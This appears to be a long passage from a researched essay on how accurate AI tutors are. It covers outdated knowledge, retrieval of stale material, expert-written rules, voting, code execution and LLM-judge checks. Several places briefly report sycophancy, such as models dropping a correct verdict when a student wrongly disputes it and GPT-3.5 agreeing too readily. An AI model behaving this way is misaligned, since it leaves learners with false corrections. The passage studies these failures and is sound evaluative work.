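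Current models do better, but they still have more trouble with functions that have changed. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in missing function calls, name functions from their descriptions and list a function's arguments. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on changed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. Letting models reason at length raised their scores but did not close the gap.

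Outdated knowledge explains only part of that gap. When GPT-5.5 had to choose a function, it picked one from the wrong version in about 1% of cases or fewer. It more often picked a valid function that did the wrong job. Outdated arguments were more common, making up 4% to 6% of those it listed for functions whose arguments had changed. A current tutor may therefore seldom recommend a removed function like `scipy.histogram` but still use outdated arguments like `normed`.

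Telling a model which version to use did not measurably change its scores, but describing the required function raised them by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models have learned little about which details belong to which version, so the version number does little to help them.

They tested models without web search or other tools because, they reasoned, a model looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and an outdated answer gives no sign of one. This is a good argument against letting the model decide when to search, but a weaker one against search in general, because a tutor's software can retrieve the documentation for every programming question. How much that would help these newer models has not been measured, but Ashik and colleagues' results for older models suggest that it would remove many of the errors, though not all.

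A model can also teach material that is newer than what the course uses. Rasyidi and Faiz asked 17 models for code in three versions of Qiskit, a library for quantum computing. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 72% of the time for version 0.43, from 2023, and 85% for version 2.0, from March 2025, but only 43% for version 1.3, which came between them. When they asked GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for version 1.3 code, its code passed 25% of the time in that version and 69% in version 2.0. The scoring probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because working code that produced a deprecation warning did not count as a pass. Even so, a class that uses an older version may get code that works in a newer version but not in its own.

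Rasyidi and Faiz also gave each model its failed code, the error message and notes on what had changed between versions. This fixed the code in 19% to 59% of attempts, depending on the model. Repairs for version 2.0 succeeded far more often than those for version 1.3.

### Changing the model instead

Developers could also try to correct what the model has learned. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of adjusting a model to use the replacement for a deprecated function. The most effective also changed the model's behaviour on unrelated code. Lin and colleagues reduced this side effect by leaving unchanged the parts of the model that mattered for all functions. Liu, He and colleagues trained models to avoid deprecated functions without specifying a replacement, and found this much harder for functions deprecated after the model's cutoff.

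Both studies used models with at most 3 billion parameters. A school that rents a commercial model usually cannot adjust it in this way, so for most tutors the practical options are a newer model or better material in the prompt.

### Superseded guidelines and rules

A student may learn outdated medical advice without any sign that it is wrong, whereas code that calls a removed function usually produces an error message. Guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, used to list a whole-body radioactive iodine scan as routine for some invasive thyroid cancers that surgeons cannot remove. The current version prioritises immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment. A tutor that describes the scan as routine would be repeating many older sources that were accurate when they were written.

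Some fields change faster than others. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, had experts compare a 2025 test of medical models with the latest guidelines. For the main type of liver cancer, whose guideline changes one to three times a year, the test's answers were still right for 92.2% of the questions. For the most common type of lung cancer, whose guideline changes four to six times a year, they were right for only 43.8%. When the researchers trained a small model on current guidance, its score on the lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, probably in part because the test marked correct answers wrong. A school that checks an AI tutor against an old answer key could have the same problem.

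Huang and colleagues also built a test of 1,992 cases in which the model must work out a cancer's stage, a standard measure of how far it has developed. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were right in 65% to 67% of cases. Staging is difficult even for a model with current knowledge, so these scores don't show how many errors come from outdated rules. Before its extra training, the small model was right in 54.5% of cases where the rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, compared with 62.6% where they had changed less often. Outdated knowledge could explain this gap, but rules that need frequent revision may also be more complicated.

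Giving the model the guidelines helped less here than giving models documentation did in programming. With retrieval, the small model's accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 59.6%, and the share of cases where it got both the answer and the reasoning right fell from 50.7% to 47.2%. A larger model might well make better use of the same passages.

Legal rules vary by place as well as date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on higher American limits and did not mention that the European Union had adopted 15 as a limit in February 2024. Pęzik and colleagues treat this as outdated knowledge, but American and European rules can both be in force at once, so a tutor would also need to know where the learner lives. Similarly, when an exam board drops a topic from its syllabus, the old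 explanation remains true but no longer helps a student prepare for that board's exam.

### When the supplied document is out of date

Retrieval can also introduce an outdated answer that the model would not have given by itself. Most retrieval software ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and a close match may be old. Suppose a course collection contains a 2018 handout called "Histograms in SciPy" and the current NumPy documentation. If a learner asks about histograms in SciPy, the handout matches the question more closely than the correct NumPy page, which may not mention SciPy. The software then passes the handout to the model with an instruction to answer from the course materials. A model that would otherwise have recommended `numpy.histogram` may instead recommend the removed function from the handout.

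An outdated handout could plausibly lead a model to give an outdated reply, since Wang and colleagues found that the same models used old functions far more often when the surrounding code was old. Continuing code is somewhat different from using a retrieved handout, so their percentages cannot be applied directly. An LLM judge that compares the outdated reply with the handout would probably approve it, because the two agree.

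Tutoring software can filter out outdated material before the model writes anything if each document in its collection is labelled with the version it describes or the period in which it applies. The software first removes every document that doesn't fit the course, then ranks the rest by how well they match the question. In the example, it would drop the 2018 handout for a class using current SciPy and keep it for a class that still runs a 2018 version. This is better than always preferring the newest document, which would give material on a later version to a class that uses Qiskit 1.3.

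Kuhar and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), found that retrieving documentation for the right version can improve a model's code. Cipollone and colleagues found that telling the model the version made no difference but describing the function did, which suggests that the software should use the version number to select documents instead of relying on the model to account for it.

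Someone has to keep the labels up to date by recording when each document stops applying. A lung cancer guideline that changes up to six times a year needs much more of this work than a page on long division. The tutor also needs information about which software version the learner is using, which is easy to get when a whole class shares one installation but harder when a learner works alone and has never checked.

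## The case for letting expert-written rules and materials decide what is correct

An AI tutor normally works out what is true about the problem and the learner's attempt, and also puts that into words. Most of the errors covered so far arise in the first task, which people who favour expert-written rules would not leave to the language model. They want the software to have the correct answer and a verdict on the learner's step before the model writes anything.

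The argument is strongest in school mathematics. A short program solves a linear equation correctly every time, so there is little reason to have a model solve the same equation thousands of times a day with some chance of a slip each time. If an expert finds a mistake in a rule, one correction fixes it for every later learner. A rule also gives the same verdict however confident or upset the student sounds, so sycophancy cannot change it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) states that "Correctness must come from outside the model" and cites evidence that models giving feedback on programs have "corrected" code that was right, missed real bugs and given unstable answers.

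### Model tracing

Model tracing is a well-established way for a rule-based tutor to judge a step. The "model" is a set of if-then rules, not a language model, and it represents the knowledge a student needs for the task. The National Academies' *Technology and Assessment* (2002) explains that the tutor uses this model to interpret and respond to each student action. Experts write rules for correct steps and common mistakes.

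Suppose the problem is 3x + 5 = 20 and a learner writes 3x = 25.

1. The program applies its rules to 3x + 5 = 20. A correct rule subtracts 5 from both sides and gives 3x = 15. One faulty rule moves the 5 across the equals sign without changing its sign, which gives 3x = 25. Another faulty rule removes the 5 from the left side only, which gives 3x = 20.
2. The program compares the learner's line with these results and finds that it matches the first faulty rule.
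3. The program marks the step wrong and selects the hint attached to that rule, such as "You added 5 on the right. What would remove the 5 from the left, and what must you then do on the right?" The expert wrote this hint with a gap for the number, and the program fills in the 5.
4. The software sends the hint to the language model, together with the equation and the learner's line, and tells the model to reword the hint without adding any mathematics.
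5. The model writes something like "Getting rid of the 5 was a good idea. What did you do to the left side to make it disappear, and did you do the same on the right?"

A traditional tutor stops after the third step and shows the stored hint, or a stock reply if the mistake matches no faulty rule.

The arrangement can still produce false content. A learner who misreads 20 as 30 and correctly subtracts 5 also arrives at 3x = 25. The program is right to reject the line, but the hint then explains a sign mistake that the learner never made. The program may also reject an awkward but valid step that its authors did not foresee, such as dividing everything by 3 first to get x + 5/3 = 20/3. Algebra software can prevent that by checking that the old and new equations have the same solution (x = 5), although this check does not show why a wrong step is wrong.

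The language model can then spoil a good hint while rewording it. It might tell the learner to add 5 to both sides, or give away 3x = 15. If the learner asks, "But why can't I just move the 5 across?", there may be no rule for that question, so the model would have to answer without one.

### What the rules cost

Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025), in *TutorGym*, report that a rule-based tutor can take as much as 200 to 300 hours of development for each hour of instruction. Designers usually start by studying what experts know and what students misunderstand, and they often revise the tutor after seeing how students use it. If 10,000 learners take an hour-long lesson, 250 hours of development comes to a minute and a half per learner, but for a single class of 26 it comes to nearly ten hours per learner, which is more work than any school would take on.

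Better tools have reduced the time needed to build these tutors. With example-tracing, the author works through a problem in the tutor's interface, demonstrating right and wrong steps, and the software generalises from them. Developers who used this method needed roughly 50 to 100 hours of work for each hour of instruction. Authors using the ASSISTments Builder, a simpler tool for people who don't program, needed 28 to 40. That is still a lot of time for a teacher who needs a new worksheet within days.

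### Language models as judges of learners' steps

Weitekamp and colleagues tested whether a designer could skip this work and ask a language model to judge the steps instead. They connected four models to existing rule-based tutors covering 223 topics. At many points in many problems, they showed a model the state of the screen and a possible next step, and asked whether the step was correct. They also asked the models to produce a correct next step themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were fairly typical:

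| Family of tutors | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Own next step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTAT Mathtutors (10 topics) | 61.9% | 36.2% | 56.5% |
| Apprentice Tutors (30 topics) | 86.5% | 46.6% | 64.2% |
| OATutor (183 topics) | 79.6% | 38.9% | 52.1% |

None of the four models rejected more than half of the wrong steps, and Weitekamp and colleagues conclude, slightly too harshly, that none did better than chance at this. A model that answered at random would reject wrong steps as often as correct ones, so the first two columns would add up to 100%. Claude's total is 98% for the CTAT tutors, which is no better than guessing, but 133% for the Apprentice Tutors. It had some ability to tell right steps from wrong ones there, but it would still have missed more than half of the mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 92% of the correct steps in OATutor but also 89% of the wrong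 ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a step was correct.

The comparison favours the rule-based tutors because it treats their own judgements as the correct answers. Some of the CTAT tutors accept dozens of next steps, depending on what the student has already filled in, and the models had to work out which steps were acceptable from a text description of the screen. GPT-4o accepted only 28% of correct steps in those tutors, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it had more trouble with the interface than with the mathematics. Many of the wrong steps used in the comparison also came from another language model, because student data were available only for the Apprentice Tutors.

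In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) gave five OpenAI models 110 college algebra problems generated by the Apprentice Tutors. On average, the models got 85.5% of the final answers right, and GPT-4o got 97.3%. Evaluators then posed as students and asked each model to tutor them on 30 problems without revealing the answer. About 90% of these 150 dialogues were good tutoring by the evaluators' rubric, but only 56.6% were free of errors.

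Part of the gap arises because a dialogue gives a tutor many chances to be wrong. If each reply were correct 94.5% of the time, independently of the others, only 57% of ten-reply dialogues would be entirely correct. Gupta and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the tutor's, and it got 25 of these comparisons wrong, sometimes over a difference in notation as small as 2/4 versus 0.5, which algebra software handles easily.

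All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at finding mistakes. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested thirteen models in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest. The leading models solved nearly all the problems, including ones written specially for the study, and every model found nearly all the errors planted in student solutions. The solutions were artificial and neatly typeset, with at most one error each, so real homework would probably be harder. Even so, the claim that language models in general cannot spot a wrong step is no longer plausible.

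The models in *TrussTutor-Bench* differed in whether they stuck to a correct judgement when the student wrongly disputed it. This somewhat changes the case for rules, which in 2024 could be that models didn't recognise mistakes. With current models, a better argument is that a stored verdict stays the same when a student disputes it. The software would need to repeat the verdict to the model at every turn, since a model that receives it only once may still abandon it three messages later.

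### Keeping track of what the learner knows

Rule-based tutors also estimate which skills a learner has mastered, and use the estimate to choose the next problem. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, argue that language models make these estimates badly and so should not act as tutors on their own. They compared Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with deep knowledge tracing, a specialised neural network trained on records of students' answers. The data came from about 8,000 users of ASSISTments, an American mathematics platform. Each system had to predict from a student's past results whether the next answer would be right.

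The measure was the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The specialised network scored 0.83 and Llama scored 0.69. Extra training on the same student records raised Llama's score to 0.77, but that training took 198 hours on two powerful processors, while the specialised network took 51 seconds to train on a modest one.

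Hooshyar and colleagues also counted how often a system's estimate of mastery moved the wrong way, for example by falling after a correct answer. Llama's estimates did this 50% of the time before the extra training and 45% afterwards. The specialised network's did it 41% of the time, which is better but hardly supports the researchers' description of its updates as "directionally correct".

The experiment gave Llama quiz numbers and skill names, but not the questions. This was a hard test for Llama because a language model's main strength is reading text. Li and colleagues, cited by Hooshyar and colleagues, found that GPT-4 could match specialised networks at predicting the next answer when it received rich descriptions of the questions. The system that beat Llama was also a neural network that learned from data, with no expert-written rules. The experiment therefore gives a reason to use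 a separate component for tracking learners, but it is weak evidence for having experts write the rules.

Hooshyar and colleagues describe a study in which Borchers and Shou gave three models 75 situations from a rule-based tutor. Each situation included the problem, the student's steps, the tutor's hints and other details, and Borchers and Shou removed one detail at a time to see whether the models' replies changed. The replies changed detectably only when the student's wrong steps were missing. Giving a model more information about a learner evidently doesn't ensure that the model will use it, which is an argument for letting a rule-based program select the hint.

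### Giving the model vetted solutions

Most schools can't spend 200 hours on a lesson, but a teacher can write a solution and a few common mistakes in minutes. In this looser version of the approach, the expert supplies the correct answer and the language model compares the learner's work with it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutor version, and some with only their notes and textbook. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports how often the plain chatbot was wrong. The researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of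 the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time, with logical errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%.

The tutor version used the same GPT-4 model with a longer prompt. For one problem, finding the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. It also included instructions for what to do if the student gave the slope as 2 instead of 2/3, or reached 2x − 3y + c = 0 without finding c. The model was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Vetted material can also contain mistakes. This prompt described the lesson as being about conditional propositions, a topic in logic, although that probably did no harm.

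Bastani and colleagues mainly infer from the tutor version's design that it "rarely makes mistakes". The test that produced the 51% figure required a final answer, which the tutor version withholds, so it could not score that version.

The students' practice marks are indirect evidence that the supplied solutions helped. On problems that plain GPT-4 always solved correctly, the researchers estimate the gain over notes and textbooks at about 36 points out of 100 for the plain version and 34 for the tutor version. On problems where plain GPT-4 always made a logical error, the plain version's gain disappeared, while the tutor version's stayed about the same. The tutor version's advantage therefore came mostly from problems that GPT-4 could not solve alone. However, practice marks don't measure learning. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than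 the textbook group, which the researchers attribute mainly to copying, and students who had used the tutor version scored about the same as that group.

An expert can therefore solve the problem for the model. It is harder for an expert to take over comparing each learner's answer with the solution, and Herklotz and colleagues measured errors in that step. For the Munich statistics exam, the software gave GPT-4 each task, the lecturers' solution, the marking guidelines and the student's answer, but 167 of the 2,389 pieces of feedback (7.0%) still contained at least one error.

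Students who most needed help got the least accurate feedback. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% on right answers. This makes sense, because a right answer closely resembles the lecturers' stored solution, which gives little guidance on mistakes they didn't expect. Listing common mistakes in the prompt, as the Turkish teachers did, should help with some of these cases.

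The errors were also concentrated in a few tasks. Of the 38 tasks, 13 had no errors, while two accounted for 64 of the 167. One was the quartile question, where the feedback relied on the wrong table. The other used a variable named "children in the household", which was 1 for households with any children and 0 for the rest, but the feedback treated it as the number of children. Somebody who read a sample of the feedback on each task could have found both problems and reworded the prompts. If that had worked, the error rate would have dropped to about 4.3%.

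Other errors came from the supplied solution. GPT-4 rejected "0.3021 euros" because the stored answer was "30 cents", and it might have accepted the answer if it had received no solution. A program that converted both amounts to euros and allowed for rounding would have accepted it, and the software could then have passed that result to GPT-4. This restores part of the stricter approach for questions with numerical answers, with far less work than writing a full set of rules.

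This evidence doesn't establish how much supplying solutions reduces errors. The 51% and 7% figures come from different questions and count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect. A Harvard trial by Kestin, Miller and colleagues, which Weitekamp and colleagues cite, found that students learned more from an AI physics tutor than from active learning in class. But learning gains don't measure accuracy, and a comparison with classroom teaching can't isolate the effect of the material that experts gave the tutor. A direct test would run the same tutor on the same questions with and without the solutions, and have experts mark every reply.

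### Textbook passages in place of solutions

A teacher cannot write a solution for a question that nobody has asked yet. Retrieving passages from a vetted textbook partly solves this problem. It protects against errors less well than a stored solution does, because the passage may not answer the question and the model's answer may not follow the passage, as sometimes happened with programming documentation.

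One of the larger examples is Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda use over WhatsApp. Its developers and a group of researchers added two features based on GPT-3.5. The first was a short conversation about the idea that people can improve at mathematics through practice. The software fixed the order of topics, ended every message with a question, limited the conversation to ten turns and screened each message for offensive or dangerous content. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 students had 8,755 of these conversations, and the researchers found nothing objectionable in GPT-3.5's messages.

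This is good evidence that a tightly scripted conversation can be safe, but not that it will be mathematically accurate, because the conversations weren't about solving problems and the filters screened for abuse, violence and similar content. GPT-3.5 sometimes agreed too readily. In 40 conversations where a student's message called for some caution or correction but had passed the filter, the model responded properly in 37 and ignored the problem or hedged in 3.

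The researchers tested retrieval separately, on 51 conceptual questions such as "How do I multiply fractions?" that students had posted on a mathematics forum. For each question, the software found one section of a prealgebra textbook. GPT-3.5 then wrote one answer without the textbook, one with instructions to use the section only if it was relevant, and one with instructions to refer to it regardless. Nine educators and designers ranked the three answers and preferred the second kind. Answers of the third kind stayed closer to the textbook but were no more popular than those written without it.

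A likely reason is that only about a third of the retrieved sections were even partly relevant to the question, but the researchers did not find a clear link between relevance and the rankings. The educators also ranked the answers by preference, so the experiment did not measure how many were false. Letting the model disregard a poor match seems sensible, but then the model is again deciding what is true. It would probably need to do this less often with a collection of short answers to students' most common questions than with a whole textbook.

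### Narrow coverage

The main objection to expert-written rules is that they cover so few cases. Nobody can list every acceptable essay on the causes of the First World War, and even in algebra a learner can ask a question that no expert foresaw. A tutor that can respond only when a rule applies loses most of what makes AI tutors attractive.

*Arapai* (2026) describes a hybrid tutor for places with poor internet access. Rules check the learner's answers, and a small language model running on the learner's own device writes explanations and feedback. The designers chose this split because a compressed model with 2 billion parameters would probably approve wrong algebra or miss mistakes. They report 100% accuracy for the rules on "enumerable answer types", meaning questions whose acceptable answers can be listed. That result is close to true by definition, and it doesn't cover the model's explanations.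 The system doesn't yet handle open-ended answers.

Rules can also cover far more problems than their authors write out. The Apprentice Tutors generate new problems on topics such as factoring polynomials and solving logarithmic equations, and use the same rules to check answers to all of them. Algebra software lets a tutor accept any equivalent form of an answer. Weitekamp and colleagues also cite systems that learn a tutor's rules when a person teaches them interactively for minutes, which could eventually make the 200-hour estimate obsolete.

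Outside mathematics, rules tend to control the conversation instead of its content. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026) describes a system that helps learners reflect on their own work. Rules can determine when the system calls the language model, for instance only after the learner has seen a preset question drawn from learning theory, and can then structure the model's instructions and filter its output. This keeps the discussion on track but does little for accuracy, because there is no stored answer to compare with a reply about the learner's own experience.

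A simple calculation shows how much coverage matters. Let c be the share of replies that the rules cover, a the error rate on those replies, and b the error rate when the model answers alone. Then:

overall error rate = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Suppose the rules cover 80% of replies, with error rates of 0.5% on covered replies and 10% on the rest (illustrative values). The overall error rate is 0.4% + 2% = 2.4%, and five out of six errors come from replies that no rule covers. Perfecting the existing rules would only lower the overall rate to 2%, while extending them to 95% of replies would lower it to about 1%.

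The same formula helps estimate when rules stop being worth the money. Compared with a model that always answers alone, the rules remove c × (b − a) errors per reply, or 7.6 per 100 replies with the values above. If a better model were wrong only 1% of the time, the same rules would remove 0.4 errors per 100 replies, and 200 hours of expert work for one class would be hard to justify. A stored solution that takes a teacher five minutes to write might still be worthwhile.

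Even a limited set of rules lets the program record when a learner's step matches none of them, and a better model doesn't automatically provide that record. The model has to reply to those unmatched steps without a stored verdict, so the software can reserve slower checks, or a teacher's time, for these replies and send the rest straight to the learner.

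## The case for automatic checks before delivery

For replies that no expert-written rule covers, supporters of automatic checks would have software test the language model's draft before the learner sees it.

The best argument for automatic checks is the amount of content to check. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, describe Campus AI, a study app that turns students' own notes and readings into exercises. The app produced 567,000 separate points to learn for about 13,000 students, and only one student practised most of these points. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, report that checking one mathematics hint by hand took 37.6 seconds on average. At that speed, checking one exercise for each of Campus AI's points would take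 about 5,900 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

Automatic checks are also fast enough for live chat. Several copies of a model can run at once, so ten checks need not take much longer than one. When a better model comes out, developers can put it into the checking software without rewriting any rules.

### Hints written by ChatGPT

*Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (Pardos, 2023) reports an early pilot in which ChatGPT answered 40 textbook algebra problems and each answer served as a hint. Twelve of the hints (30%) failed a manual check, all because of wrong answers and wrong working. The 77 participants, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then practised with either the ChatGPT hints that passed or hints written by human tutors. Test scores rose by 24 to 25 percentage points with the human hints,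 but with ChatGPT's they rose by 11 points in elementary algebra and 2 in intermediate algebra.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to ChatGPT. In intermediate algebra, the ChatGPT group scored 80% before any practice, compared with 51% for the other group, so it had little room to improve. The human tutors had also broken problems into small questions, while ChatGPT gave a single worked solution.

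Pardos and Bhandari then ran a larger experiment with a third group that received no hints. The 274 participants who finished it worked on one of three levels of algebra or on statistics. Each answered three questions, practised on five problems, then answered the same three questions again. All three groups found out whether their practice answers were right and could reveal the final answer.

Six undergraduates checked the answer, working and language of ChatGPT's hints. The hints failed these checks on 32% of the problems. The researchers also asked ChatGPT each question ten times. The undergraduates grouped the ten responses by final answer and kept the largest group, breaking ties at random.

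| Subject | Failed with one response | Failed with ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

These rates come from a December 2022 version of ChatGPT. Current models rarely get such problems wrong, so the improvement from repeated sampling is more informative than the rates themselves.

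Scores rose by 17.0 points with ChatGPT's hints, 11.6 with the human tutors' hints and 1.9 without hints. The gain with ChatGPT's hints was significantly larger than the gain without hints, but not significantly different from the gain with the tutors' hints (p = 0.42). The lack of a significant difference does not establish the equivalence that the paper's title claims. The experiment also did not test unchecked hints, because one of the researchers had removed every problem with a faulty hint beforehand.

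Pardos and Bhandari conclude that algebra is "primed for completely autonomous educational content generation", but about 50 problems on three textbook topics are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Every faulty hint ended in a wrong answer, and the tutoring software already stored the correct answers, so comparing the two would also have stopped all the faulty hints, without repeated sampling. Repeated sampling is more useful when a learner brings a problem that has no stored answer.

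### When voting helps

Asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer is called self-consistency. Suppose a model answers a question nine times independently, is right each time with probability p, and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. The probability that the majority is right is:

P = sum, for k = 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k)

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine answers are right. If p is 70%, the majority is right 90% of the time, but if p is 40%, it is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single answer. Voting therefore corrects a model's occasional mistakes but makes its usual ones more likely to be the final answer.

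However, wrong answers often differ from each other, and then the right answer can win the vote without a majority. If the model is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer wins about 74% of the time, with ties broken at random. So voting works well against scattered errors, like the random ones in Krestnikov's training experiments, but badly against a misconception that produces the same wrong answer each time.

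The results for ChatGPT fit this pattern. If it had been 68% likely to be right on every problem, taking the most common of ten answers would have removed most of the errors in all four subjects. But in statistics the most common answer was still wrong on about three of the 24 problems, so ChatGPT probably favoured a particular wrong answer on those. The topic was independent and mutually exclusive events, which people often confuse too.

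Voting is riskier when the model judges a learner's work. Each step is judged either right or wrong, so wrong verdicts always agree with each other. If a model accepts a certain kind of faulty step 60% of the time, taking the majority of nine verdicts raises that to 73%.

The software could instead send an answer only if at least eight of the nine responses agree. With two possible answers and p at 70%, it would send an answer about 20% of the time, and nearly all of those answers would be right. With p at 40%, it would send one only 7% of the time, but 95% of those would be wrong. A strict threshold reduces the number of wrong answers learners see, but it cannot detect a mistake the model makes consistently.

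Voting also multiplies the computing cost, and many hints have no final answer to compare in the first place.

### Running the code or the calculation

If a computer can execute part of a reply, running it is a better test than a vote among several drafts, because a mistake repeated in nine drafts will fail every time. To check a calculation, the system extracts it from the draft, translates it for algebra software, and compares the software's result with the draft's. If a draft gave the derivative of x³ as 3x, the algebra software would return 3x² and the check would stop the draft. Running a code example in the learner's version of SciPy would reveal a call to the removed function `scipy.histogram`.

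Such tests are very reliable for the part of a reply they cover, but they leave the rest unchecked. In the Munich statistics exam, some of the feedback used the wrong table, and any quartiles calculated correctly from that table would have passed a calculator check. The software may also need a language model to turn an ordinary sentence into a formula, which can introduce further errors.

Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, used test results and repaired programs to improve hints for 79 faulty Python programs written by learners. The software ran each program on a set of tests and recorded the first test the program failed. It then prompted GPT-4 for ten repaired versions, discarded any that failed a test, and kept the remaining version closest to the learner's program. GPT-4 received the failed test and the repaired program, and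 wrote a detailed explanation of the bug followed by a one-sentence hint.

Two experienced tutors counted a hint as good if it was correct, useful and clear, and did not give away too much. For exercises on basic algorithms, the extra information raised the share of good hints from 66% to 82%. For 92% of these programs, the software had found a repair that passed every test, so some verified repairs did not lead to good hints. The tests could check the repaired program but not GPT-4's description of what was wrong.

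### Testing a hint on a simulated student

Phung and colleagues then tested GPT-4's explanation by seeing whether it helped a weaker model, GPT-3.5, repair the program.

1. GPT-3.5 tries to repair the learner's program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it.
2. The software runs all 20 attempts and counts how many pass every test.
3. The software accepts the hint if the explanation did not reduce the number of successful repairs, and if there were either at least five successes with the explanation or at least three more than without it.
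4. If the hint fails, the software starts again with new repairs and a new hint. After three failed rounds it gives no hint, and a human tutor can step in.

One learner's program was supposed to detect palindromes, but it reversed the text in place and then compared the result with itself, so it classified every text as a palindrome. GPT-3.5 repaired this program twice without GPT-4's explanation and six times with it, so the hint passed the check. For another program, GPT-4's explanation was wrong in all three rounds. GPT-3.5 repaired that program eight, six and five times without the explanations and never with them, so the software gave no hint. GPT-3.5 had instructions to stop if an explanation seemed wrong, so the check depends partly on an LLM's judgment of the explanation, and the drop may exaggerate how misleading the explanations were.

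| | Basic algorithms | Text matching | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good hints, GPT-4 alone | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| Good hints, with failed test and repair | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Good hints, after the simulated-student check | 94.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Programs that received a hint after the check | 76.0% | 87.5% | 73.3% |
| Good hints, human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The final hints were about as good as the human tutors', but between an eighth and a quarter of the programs got no hint. For data analysis, the check seems a poor trade because it improved the hints by only about 2 percentage points and left 27% of the programs without one.

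The extra rounds also hide how many good hints the check rejects. With only one round, 48% of the basic algorithm programs received a hint, and 91.7% of those hints were good. Since 82% of the drafts were good before the check, it appears to have caught about 78% of the bad drafts and rejected about 46% of the good ones. These are rough estimates from 25 programs, and the bad drafts include unhelpful hints as well as false ones. Each round also requires 31 model outputs: ten repairs, one explanation with its hint, and 20 attempts by the simulated student.

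A stronger model made this check worse. When GPT-4 played the student, more than 90% of the programs received a hint, but the share of good hints for basic algorithms fell from 94.7% to 84.8% because GPT-4 often repaired the program correctly even when the explanation was wrong. Current models can repair most beginners' programs without help, so developers would have to keep an older or smaller model for this check.

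Phung, Wu and colleagues used similar hints, without the simulated student, in an online data science course (*Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, 2025). The 34 students who asked for hints rated 139 of them. Two experts judged 105 of these (76%) good, well below the 92% to 93% for similar exercises in the 2023 study. One possible reason is that students could ask for help at any point, even with an empty program.

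Students found 37 of the 105 good hints unhelpful. In ten of these cases, they apparently wanted more detail than the experts thought wise. In eight others, the hint did not address the student's main concern. For example, one student was trying to combine several spreadsheets but received a hint about whether the file path was correct.

When the experts added criteria to the rubric, such as attention to the student's main concern, they rejected all 16 hints that ignored the student's concern, earlier hints or progress. They have not yet tested how many helpful hints they would also reject using the longer rubric.

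### LLM judges with a rubric

A computer cannot check most of what a tutor writes about an essay or a historical event by running it as code, so the usual automatic check is an LLM judge with a list of criteria. The judge in DeanLLM, a system by Qian and colleagues, scores feedback on 16 criteria. Six cover its content, such as whether it is specific, and seven cover the guidance it gives, such as advice on next steps. The remaining three cover hallucinations, in which feedback misreads the assignment or the student's work, contradicts itself, or contradicts known facts.

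To test such judges, three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback that eight models had written on computer science assignments. The assignments were synthetic imitations of real coursework. The best judge overall was a version of GPT-4.1 that Qian and colleagues had trained on 100 of the labelled examples. It matched 79.8% of the human labels, slightly more than the 78.3% average for the human coders.

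The judge did much worse on hallucinations. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The trained judge scored 0.36, while the human coders averaged 0.70. The best judge without extra training, OpenAI's o3-pro, scored 0.43. Percentages can hide this weakness. GPT-4.1 without extra training or examples matched 81% of the hallucination labels but had a kappa of only 0.12, presumably because most feedback contained no hallucination, so the judge could be right most of the time while finding very few.

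These comparisons are somewhat uncertain. The human average comes from only 16 pieces of feedback. The coders could also see hallucination labels from o3 and o3-pro while they worked, which may have raised those models' agreement with the coders. Qian and colleagues describe the system as a safeguard that cannot guarantee quality, and recommend regular human audits. That seems right, especially since Khan Academy's judge also misses 41% of mathematical errors.

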